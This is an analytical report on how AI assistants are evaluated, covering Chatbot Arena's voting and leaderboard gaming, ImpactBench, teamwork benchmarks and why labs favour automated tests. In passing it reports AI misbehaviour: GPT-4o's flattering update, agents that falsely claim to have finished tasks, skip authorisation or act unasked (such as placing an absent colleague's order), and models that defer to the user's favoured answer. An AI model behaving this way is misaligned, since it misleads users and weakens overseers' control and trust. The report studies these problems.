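Asking people which of two answers they prefer is much cheaper than testing their skills or checking a sample of their finished work. It is also the only human-based measure that AI developers have adopted widely. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened in 2023 and that later became a company called LMArena, now Arena. By April 2025, according to *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025), its scores were influencing judgments about billions of dollars of investment. Developers therefore had strong reasons to raise their scores, and they would have similar reasons with any popular measure of assistance.

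### From votes to ratings

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site of the same name, where a visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one answer, calls it a tie, or says that both are bad, and only then learns the models' names. Visitors take part because they can use leading models for free. About 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024, and Sacra, an investment research firm, puts the total at 82 million votes by June 2026.

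A simple win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, in which the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. On the scale that the leaderboard uses,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A computer finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Only differences between ratings matter, so a rating of 1500 means nothing by itself.

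In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the overall ranking with 1507 points and Kimi K3 was twelfth with 1489, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The 18-point gap implies that voters who prefer one of the two models' answers will choose Fable 5's 52.6% of the time. First and second place were two points apart, less than the margin of error on either rating.

Comparing two answers has an advantage over scoring each one separately, because people's standards change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and later newcomers started out harsher than earlier ones. But among votes that picked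 a winner, the stronger model's win rate showed no trend in 2024.

Users' ratings of their assistant out of five could therefore fall even if the assistant hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues suggest having people judge some unchanged models in every period and using the results to correct the rest. When they used other models' pairs to estimate each month's drift and subtracted it, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

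### Publishing the best of many variants

Developers can test unreleased models on the site under invented names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many variants and published a score only for the one they released. It counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, along with ten from Google and none from academic labs. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on the leaderboard.

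Choosing the best score inflates a rating even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose that each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is about what 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents would give. The published rating is then too high by the following amounts on average:

| Equal variants tested | Average overstatement of the best score |
|---|---|
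| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Twenty points is more than the gap between first and twelfth place in September 2026.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was within the expected statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the best score takes advantage of that noise.

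The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues' simulations produced gains of 50 to 100 points, but these depend on the assumed differences between variants. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and points out that new votes gradually remove it. In the example with 27 variants, if the released model received three times as many new votes as it had in testing, the overstatement would fall from 20 points to 5.

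LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable when the variants really differ, since the winner will then probably be a model that voters like more, though it may not be the one that helps them most.

### Unequal access to data

Developers also receive the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Old prompts help developers prepare for new ones because some prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

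To estimate how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different shares of Arena data. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
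| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell slightly. The training therefore seems to have made the model better at Arena-style prompts without making it more capable in general.

LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on the live site. ArenaHard ranks existing models much as the live site does, but it might not do so for a model trained on similar prompts. For image generators, there is now direct evidence from the live leaderboard. Arena (2026) reported in October that a system trained on five million of its votes had lifted FLUX.2-dev to second place. Pleasing the viewer may be the main purpose of an image generator, but it isn't the main purpose of a system that gives medical advice.

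The ratings are also less comparable when models stop receiving votes. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost disappeared from the comparisons, usually without an announcement. Meanwhile the prompts were changing, with the share in Russian, for example, rising from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model that was good at Russian would keep a rating based mostly on English prompts.

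### Llama 4 Maverick and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, was second on LMArena's leaderboard with a rating of 1417. The rating came from an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation and had not released. Its answers tended to be long and enthusiastic, with many emojis. When LMArena tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd. LMArena updated its policies and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

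A high leaderboard rank is of little use to buyers who cannot get the model that earned it. The case also suggests that a developer can win many votes by tuning a model's style, although the two versions may have differed in other ways.

Later that month OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the training signals that limited flattery. Before the release, a trial with a small number of users had suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers had thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

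This episode is evidence about training on users' approval, not about leaderboards. People who click thumbs-up in ChatGPT see one answer, know which product it came from and may be talking about their own lives. Arena's voters compare two anonymous answers, which may make flattery easier to notice. However, users' approval in the small trial gave OpenAI no sign of the problem, so anyone who evaluates assistants by asking users what they like could miss similar problems.

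### Controlling for style and changing the rules

LMArena had already tried to separate style from substance. In August 2024 it introduced a ranking whose Bradley-Terry calculation includes the differences in length and formatting between the two answers. If longer answers win more often whichever models wrote them, the calculation attributes those extra wins to length instead of raising the models' ratings. Length had a much larger effect than any of the formatting features. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

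With this adjustment, the experimental Maverick placed fifth instead of second, still far above the released version's 32nd place. The adjustment covered headings, lists and bold text, but not a flattering tone. It can also overcorrect, because a longer answer sometimes wins by including a step that the shorter one left out.

After *The Leaderboard Illusion*, LMArena said it would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, and would mark retired models. If a developer tests more than ten variants at once, the released model's score is "provisional" until the model receives 2,000 new votes. Testing exactly ten avoids this label, even though choosing the best of ten equally good variants adds 15 points in the example above. LMArena's plans did not include publishing every variant's score, one of the main recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

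### Arena in 2026

The company kept growing despite the criticism. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion and said that its annualised revenue had passed $100 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The revenue comes from selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers that use these evaluations to refine their models. Arena therefore helps companies whose models it ranks learn what voters like. This makes it easier for developers to tune their models to voters' taste, though it need not bias the votes.

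Arena has also moved beyond pairwise votes. For agents, Arena treats each choice of component, such as the model in charge, as a treatment and estimates how it changes the results of people's real tasks. The leaderboard combines four signals, according to the methodology post *Agent Arena* and Arena's help page:

- how often users confirm that a task is done
- whether users praise the agent more often than they complain
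- steerability, or how often users accept the agent's attempt to fix something after they correct it
- how quickly the agent recovers from errors when it runs commands

Steerability comes closest to measuring assistance, because it depends on how well the agent responds to direction. But an agent that never needs correcting can't score on it, and users can accept a fix that doesn't work. Users' confirmation that a task is done can also be wrong, because people misjudge their own results, as the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged their speed.

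In October, Arena introduced an alignment ranking that partly addresses this. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), it measures whether models take actions that nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first version, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. A trusting user could confirm a task that an agent falsely claims to have finished, so publishing the two results together is useful.

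### Preferring a tool and benefiting from it

A vote on Arena records which answer somebody liked, not whether that person then wrote better code or made a better decision. Most voters can't know that yet, because they vote before they have used the answer for anything.

*More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025) compared people's preferences with how much they learned. Thirty people watched lecture videos and took notes with three kinds of help: a transcript, summaries that appeared during the lecture, or complete notes written by AI. They preferred the complete notes, and rated their enjoyment of the AI's text 5.30 on average, compared with 3.93 for the transcript. Yet they scored lowest on the test afterwards when they had used the complete notes, and highest with the summaries. A leaderboard based on their preferences would have put the tool they learned least from first.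 The study was small, and somebody who only needs a record of a meeting might reasonably choose the complete notes.

People can also keep overrating themselves after the help ends. In a board game experiment, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) compared 111 players who had AI advice in one round with 100 who did not. The advised players finished that round with an average of 27.3 of 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for the others. In a later round without AI, the advised players had no reliable advantage but still rated their own success higher. Those who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). The players were rating their own success rather than voting for a model, but the results suggest that user satisfaction is weak evidence of lasting benefit.

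Before using votes as a cheap substitute for a trial, an evaluator should check that both rank models in the same order. One group would vote on several models' answers to a set of tasks. A second group would do the same tasks, each person using one randomly assigned model, and the evaluator would score their work. If the rankings differed, the evaluator could use votes to measure how pleasant a model is, but not how much it helps. The evaluator would need to repeat the check, because developers who train models on votes may weaken any earlier agreement between the rankings.

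### What ImpactBench measures instead

ImpactBench scores how a model behaves towards users rather than what users think of it. It comes from a group led by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and other universities. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, reports that the current version has 809 measures, each naming a behaviour that is good or bad for users. For example, helping a student reason towards a solution is good, and doing the student's work is bad.

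MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a benchmark in which each measure has six scenarios, three with a teenage user and three with an adult. A simulated user pressures the model to behave badly over a conversation of several turns, and a second model judges whether the behaviour occurred. Across ten models, this makes 48,540 conversations.

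The models showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the bad ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, at 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a model first asked for a student's own ideas but later supplied a thesis, an outline and a complete essay. Many students would probably have voted for the essay, so ImpactBench can penalise a response that a preference leaderboard rewards. ImpactBench also gives a system no credit for doing the work alone when the user is supposed to learn from it.

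But the simulated user cannot learn anything or lose a skill. MIT Media Lab says the scores do not directly measure effects on users, and a model that passes a test of whether it supports people's independence may not make anyone more independent. The judge agreed with the majority of an outside expert panel in 83.3% of cases, though on some measures the experts often disagreed with one another.

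Developers can also train models on the published list of behaviours. A model could learn to ask "What have you tried so far?" at the start of every conversation, which would pass more of the tests but annoy users who only want a letter translated. To find out whether the behaviours help, researchers would have to randomly assign students to models with high and low scores, then test the students without AI.

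## Testing whether a metric changes what models can do or only how products are presented

A developer who wants a higher score on ImpactBench can retrain the model to draw out users' own ideas, or just add an instruction telling it to do so. Retraining might give the model a new ability, such as working out what a particular student has misunderstood, while the instruction only makes it use abilities it already has.

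The training hypothesis is that developers train for whatever people measure, so a new metric of assistance would produce models with different abilities. The framing hypothesis is that nearly every score depends on one general ability that developers will improve anyway, so a new metric would change only interfaces and marketing. In that case, the metric could still help buyers choose a product, but it would not change the direction of AI research.

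### When a benchmark redirected research

The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. AlexNet, a deep neural network, won in 2012 with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Most computer vision researchers had been designing image features by hand, but within about two years nearly all the leading entries used deep networks.

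The contest clearly changed which methods people worked on. But deep networks soon did better on most other vision tasks too, so the case also fits the framing hypothesis. The benchmark may have helped people find a better general method sooner, without creating an ability specific to the contest.

The effects of training on automatically checked answers are clearer evidence that models develop unevenly. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this training made models more accurate at mathematics but worse at abstaining when a question had no answer. If one general ability determined both scores, they should have risen together.

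### Training a model on the whole conversation

Chat models usually learn from rewards for single replies, and a clarifying question looks worse than an answer when a grader sees nothing that follows. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rewarded each reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. During training, GPT-4o-mini played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply. The reply's reward was the average, over these simulated conversations, of

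task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

where tokens measures how much text the conversation contains, λ sets the penalty for length, and interactivity is a rating from 0 to 1 by another language model. A question earns credit if it leads to a better result later.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B this way. They compared it with the untrained model, and with the untrained model under a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. The prompt changes only the framing, so this comparison bears directly on the two hypotheses. These are the results with simulated users, for the trained version that the researchers later tried on a new task:

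| | Untrained | Prompt only | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: share passing the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: accuracy | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The prompt alone produced about 61% of the trained model's gain on documents, 46% on code and 27% on mathematics. Framing therefore accounts for a good part of the improvement but not all of it.

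In a further study, 201 people recruited online each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6%. People who used it finished 10.4% faster than those with the untrained model and 15.6% faster than those with the prompted one, which often asked unnecessary questions. Of the trained model's users, 57% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% of the untrained model's users. The time saving is the more convincing result because participants rated their own documents.

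The researchers also gave a model trained only on coding conversations a mix of ambiguous and clear questions about short passages. Before this training, the model asked for clarification on 16% of the ambiguous questions and 10% of the clear ones. Afterwards, it did so on 53% and 28%. It asked more often even when the question was clear, which is a nuisance, but the gap between the two rates also grew from 7 percentage points to 25, so the model had become better at telling which questions needed clarifying.

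This is good evidence for the training hypothesis, though Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024. A current model would probably follow the prompt better, leaving less for training to add.

### Why the most accurate model may be a worse teammate

Training for teamwork is useful only if gains in accuracy don't always make a model a better teammate. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple model of a user to show why they may not. The user either accepts the AI's answer or does the task alone. A right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and doing the task alone subtracts λ points for effort.

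If the AI's confidence is q, accepting its answer is worth q − (1 − q)β on average. If the person is right with probability a, doing the task alone is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. The user should therefore accept when

q ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

For a person who is always right, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 75%. Below it the user ignores the AI, so the AI's accuracy on those cases makes no difference to the team. Here are two made-up models on 100 multiple-choice cases:

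| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right when above the threshold | 57 of 60 | 76 of 80 |
| Right when below the threshold | 28 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| Accuracy alone | 85% | 82% |
| Team's score | 74 | 82 |

Model B is less accurate than Model A, but it gives the user 20 more answers worth accepting. Model A's extra accuracy comes from cases the person does anyway.

Bansal and colleagues retrained two types of simple classifier to improve the team's score, using four real datasets that covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The team's expected score, calculated from the classifier's own probabilities, rose in six of the eight comparisons. But its score based on whether decisions were actually right or wrong fell in all eight.

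In four of the eight, the retrained team scored 0.5 points per case, which is what the person would earn by doing every case alone. The classifier had probably become too unsure for the user to accept any of its recommendations. The mathematics shows that a more accurate classifier isn't necessarily a better teammate, but the experiments don't show that training on a team score produces a better one. The experiments also simulated a perfectly rational user, and real people don't follow a threshold so consistently.

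### What research on automation leaves out

Other properties of a good teammate may need training that developers have little reason to do when a benchmark scores only the finished work. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) calls for "white box agents" that reveal their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, so that a person can step in partway through.

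An interface can display intermediate steps only if the model works in steps that people recognise. Models learn such steps from records of how people did the work, including drafts and revisions. Programmers have published enormous numbers of these records in code repositories, but lawyers and doctors have not. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents learned to produce finished programs directly, with no source code for anyone to read. They think programmers would find that such agents replaced them instead of extending what they could do.

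They also want agents that respond quickly enough for a real conversation. If a colleague leaves the room for 20 minutes after every question, the other person is delegating rather than collaborating. Most benchmarks don't reward speed, and a model that thinks longer often scores higher.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Passi (2026) makes a similar complaint about oversight and argues that developers should give overseers' needs as much weight as an agent's capability. Neither work includes an experiment showing that a metric would bring about these changes. Unger and Narayanan also acknowledge that companies already collect records of people's work to automate it. The data that would make an agent easier to follow could also make it better at working alone.

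### One general ability behind many scores

The main evidence for the framing hypothesis is that models' scores on very different tests tend to rise together. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this for safety benchmarks. They calculated a capabilities score from 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the weighted combination of results that varied most between models, and it accounted for 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capabilities score.

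Several supposedly distinct benchmarks measured much the same thing as the ordinary tests. Their correlation with those tests was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena's ratings. The ordinary tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a general improvement is presented as progress on safety. Developers could also present a general improvement as progress on assisting people.

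But even in 2024, more capable models tended to do worse on one benchmark. They were more likely to repeat back an answer the user favoured, and the correlation between capability and avoiding this was −0.67.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test of 18 models on 240 tasks. Each model works in a small team of AI systems with a teammate scripted to cause trouble, for example by demanding an unsafe shortcut or withholding a fact. The score counts only tasks that the model can do alone when it has all the information, so a failure should reflect poor teamwork rather than lack of ability. Yet across the 17 models with both figures, the correlation between this score and a general index of capability was 0.92.

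Across all 17 models, the capability and teamwork rankings have a correlation of 0.89, but among the six best teammates it is −0.66. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 are within a point of each other on the capability index but 11 points apart in teamwork. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the index but comes fourth in teamwork. Six models are too few to show that capability harms teamwork, but they do show that a buyer choosing among the leading models can't rely on the capability index.

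One skill, handling conflict, did not improve with capability. When a teammate pushed for a worse division of resources and threatened to leave, more capable models gave in more often, and they scored slightly lower on this skill (a correlation of −0.34). This is weak evidence of a separate ability, because with 17 models a correlation of that size could be chance. The scoring also gives half marks for holding firm without reaching the best deal and none for giving in, even though the deals models reached by giving in were worth 93% of the best possible total.

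Some collaborative behaviour may also come with greater capability, without special training. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), four models moved through a maze with a human partner. The three that could nearly always finish alone tended to involve the person when the person had the shorter route. The weakest model did not show this tendency.

These correlations can't show whether teamwork can improve without general ability, because they describe models as developers train them today. If nobody trains for teamwork, models will differ mainly in general ability. Height and weight are closely correlated among children, but a child can still gain weight without growing taller. Only an experiment that trains models for teamwork can show how much it can improve separately from general ability.

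Scores on a metric that includes people can also change because the participants changed, which would support neither hypothesis. In a pilot study of forecasting, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) found that curiosity, humility and taking other people's perspectives distinguished those who gained most from AI, while differences between models' benchmark scores did not.

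### Why a tool tends to become an agent

Even if a metric led to better assistants, users might turn them into autonomous systems. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, where a "tool" gives people information to act on and an "agent" acts by itself.

The argument is partly economic, because removing the person becomes more valuable as the software improves. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. The argument is also about intelligence. An agent can answer questions better by choosing which data to examine, running experiments and deciding how long to think. It can also simply answer, as a tool does, so it should be able to match any tool and beat it whenever acting helps.

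This reasoning applies to the best possible agent and, as Gwern notes, assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. Liu and colleagues' tests of command-line agents show that current agents often haven't learned this, since they finish tasks while ignoring constraints or skipping authorisation. The argument also assumes that people want only the result, but someone learning to write gains little from an agent that writes the essay for them. For work where only the result matters, though, a leaderboard score wouldn't remove the economic pressure.

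Economists who favour assistance also define it by its effects, not by how the technology works. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) calls a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Its examples include hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics. One guides untrained people through each step of a repair, which makes expertise less valuable. Another recommends tests to a trained mechanic, handles the paperwork and generates practice cases. Both tools could probably run on the same underlying model.

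Acemoglu and colleagues also point out that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless, while a collaborator can be useful despite many faults. That is a good reason to use today's AI as an assistant, but the reason weakens as models become more reliable. Some of what people now call assistive AI may therefore just be AI that isn't yet reliable enough to work alone.

Patents suggest that the same incentives already shape development. In *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) draw on an analysis of 24,758 AI patents and report that automation far outweighs support for human work. They attribute this partly to rewards for cutting labour costs and partly to the difficulty of designing systems that support people well. A new metric would address the design difficulty better than the rewards for cutting labour costs.

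### Four tests for a proposed metric

A funder or developer can investigate a proposed metric before adopting it.

**Does it rank models differently from autonomous benchmarks?** The evaluator ranks the same models on both and calculates

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For the 17 models in Wu, Pappu and colleagues' data, the squared differences add up to 90, which gives 0.89. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low. A low figure is not enough, because a metric made of random numbers would also have one. The evaluator should check that the metric gives a similar ranking when repeated with new tasks, and should calculate ρ separately for the leading models.

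One test compares training on the metric with training on autonomous tasks. The evaluator trains one copy of a model on each for the same amount of time, then tests both copies working with people and working alone. A third copy gets only a new prompt. Suppose the original model scores 60 with people and 55 alone. If training on the metric raises the score with people to 70 and autonomous training raises it only to 62, the metric rewards something other than autonomous ability. If autonomous training raises it to 69, the metric adds almost nothing.

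**Does adding autonomy alone raise the score?** This test keeps the model the same but gives it more tools, more time or permission to act without asking. Some increase in the score is harmless, since better tools also help assistants. But if the score rises as the person does less, developers can raise it by removing the person.

**Does the trained ability carry over to a new interface?** The evaluator tests the trained model and the original in a scaffold that neither training nor tuning used, without the special instructions. If the trained model still does better, the model itself has changed; otherwise, the improvement came from the product.

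### Applying the tests to teamwork and to asking questions

Two measures have enough published results for a partial assessment. The first scores how well a model works with a scripted teammate or user, as a cheap substitute for measuring uplift with real people. The second scores abstention, including asking for clarification when a request is unclear.

| | Teamwork with a scripted partner | Asking or abstaining when unsure |
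|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with autonomous scores | 0.89 for Wu, Pappu and colleagues; between about 0 and 0.75 for Liu and colleagues | Depends on the formula: 0.20 or 0.96 in 2024 |
| Training moves it separately | Not tested on either benchmark | Partly shown, for one small model |
| Autonomy alone raises it | Not tested directly | Not tested directly |
| Survives a change of interface | Rankings change; no trained model tested | Carried over to a new task; not tested in a new scaffold |

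The correlation between how well models collaborate and how well they work alone depends on the benchmark and the scaffold. In Liu and colleagues' results for 11 models, the rank correlation is about 0.75 in Claude Code, 0.3 in Codex and zero in Terminus-2. CentaurBench, in which models advised a weaker model, found only a modest correlation between assisting and automating.

The collaboration rankings vary with the scaffold, the program around the model, so the low correlations may not favour the training hypothesis. The rankings from Claude Code and Terminus-2 have a correlation of only about 0.1, though each has a correlation of about 0.6 with the ranking from Codex. The rankings for working alone also vary between scaffolds, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.8. A developer could therefore gain many places by changing the scaffold, as the framing hypothesis predicts.

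Greater autonomy could raise or lower a teamwork score. Wu, Pappu and colleagues reward initiative. In one of their tasks, GPT-6 Astra found that a supplier's prices were about to rise and placed an absent colleague's approved £18,640 order early. Liu and colleagues penalise agents that take high-impact actions without permission. Training an agent to act unasked might therefore raise its score on the first benchmark and lower it on the second. More reasoning effort raised the scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points on Wu, Pappu and colleagues' benchmark, but this doesn't show how acting with less supervision would affect scores.

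The most useful missing evidence on teamwork would come from training a current model on half of the scripted situations, then testing it on the other half, in another scaffold and with real people. For now, the evidence mostly favours the framing hypothesis.

A metric for abstention is more likely to measure a separate ability, if the evaluator picks the right formula. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of how well a model's confidence matches its results. Calibration error, which measures only the mismatch, had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96. A model that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Their average squared errors are 0.0475 and 0.24, so the more accurate model gets the better Brier score. The Brier score makes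 up a third of Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score, which may therefore partly reflect accuracy. The correlations date from 2024 and may not hold for current models, but recalculating them would take little work.

CollabLLM's results on ambiguous questions show that training can improve a model's judgment about when to ask for clarification. The main results don't show whether the same training changed the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, so they don't establish that this judgment can change independently of the abilities those benchmarks measure. They also don't compare the trained model with a prompt-only model on the ambiguous questions.

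Giving a model more autonomy would probably raise some abstention scores. With a search engine, it can look up facts it would otherwise have declined to give, and so score higher when wrong answers are penalised. But it can't use search to find out which of two meanings the user intended. Testing the same model with and without search, separately on missing facts and on ambiguous requests, would show which part of the score still depends on a person.

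The interface also matters, since Codex-5.1-mini asked questions roughly three times as often in one scaffold as in another. To separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, researchers would have to train a current model to ask good questions, then run it and the original in both scaffolds.

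## Why labs prefer automated benchmarks and what would make them report others

Outsiders usually cannot retrain the leading AI labs' best models, so most of the missing experiments on teamwork depend on the labs. The labs have strong practical reasons to rely on automated benchmarks instead.

### Cost and speed

A lab saves many versions of a model during training and needs to know which is best. With an automated benchmark, it can often test them all overnight, because hundreds of copies can work at once. It can also rerun the same tasks a year later, whereas a person who has solved a problem once will solve it faster the next time. Nobody has to recruit participants or, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, get an ethics board to approve the study. And if a program marks the answers, the lab can use similar tasks to generate rewards in training.

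Trials with people are much slower. METR collected the data for its first trial with programmers from February to June 2025. Anthropic released Claude 4 in May, so the Claude models the programmers mostly used were out of date before the trial ended. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. If the 246 tasks took two hours each on average, their pay came to about $74,000 (246 × 2 × $150), not counting METR's own staff. The trial tested AI tools in general, and comparing two models would have cost more.

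Other tests in this report give a sense of the range:

| Test | What the figure covers | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial | Programmers' pay, at two hours per task | $74,000 |
| ChatBench | Basic pay for 650 crowd workers using two chatbots | $3,250 |
| GDPval | Running GPT-5 once on 220 office tasks | $170 |
| GDPval | One expert review of each of the 220 results | $19,000 |

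Crowd workers can answer multiple-choice questions for a few dollars, but tests of professional work require professionals. In GDPval, reviewing GPT-5's work costs more than 100 times as much as producing it, which helps explain why labs prefer tasks that a program can grade.

Labs would also have to pay participants again for each new model. Detecting a five-point difference between two assistants on CentaurEval's programming tasks would take about 1,340 attempts with each, and an attempt can last an hour. At $50 an hour, the rate in METR's later trial, participants would cost up to $67,000 per model.

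Automated tests are becoming expensive too, because agents often do better when they can use more computing power. METR's review of capability measures cites AlphaCode, a 2022 programming system whose success rate rose from almost zero on a single attempt to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Evaluators therefore have to choose a limit. In a recent evaluation, the UK government's AI Security Institute set it at 2.5 million tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, 1,000 runs that reached this limit would cost $12,500. With a limit ten times higher, they could cost $125,000, more than the programmers' pay in METR's trial.

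A leading lab could afford either kind of test. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and use at the 90th percentile was worth $23,000. The pay for METR's whole trial would cover about a month of the median researcher's use, or just over three days of use at the 90th percentile. The delay therefore probably deters labs more than the price does.

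Professional habits also favor automated benchmarks. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab traces part of the preference for solo tests to the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds by passing for a human. Kulveit and colleagues expect some researchers to object that studying users is not "pure" AI research and belongs to a separate field, human-computer interaction. That field has established ways to measure trust and mental effort, but they rely on questionnaires, trained observers or participants who think aloud. These methods are hard to use on a leaderboard that receives hundreds of remote, often anonymous entries.

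### What OpenAI wants to know

Labs also choose measures that match their goals. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In its September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, the company described its progress and said it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction.

A November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, examines how much coding agents speed up the company's research. EconoTimes gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

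| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better agents may not explain all of the increase.

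Unaided success is a sensible measure for a company that wants to automate research, but it leaves out much of what agents contribute now. In September OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Suppose an agent learned to ask one good question on tasks it would otherwise fail. Researchers would get more done, but if answering the question counts as an intervention, the unaided success rate would not change.

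OpenAI could report its agents' success with and without human help side by side with little extra work, because it already classifies their sessions in both ways. In September it charted success and intervention rates together. The side-by-side figures would still not measure uplift, because they would not show what the researchers could have done without agents.

The November report comes closer to measuring uplift, with a hypothetical question about what researchers would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff. METR's first trial gives reason to doubt such estimates, since the programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The answers also don't separate assistance from replacement, because a researcher who would give up 40% of their team may value agents mainly as substitutes for those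 colleagues.

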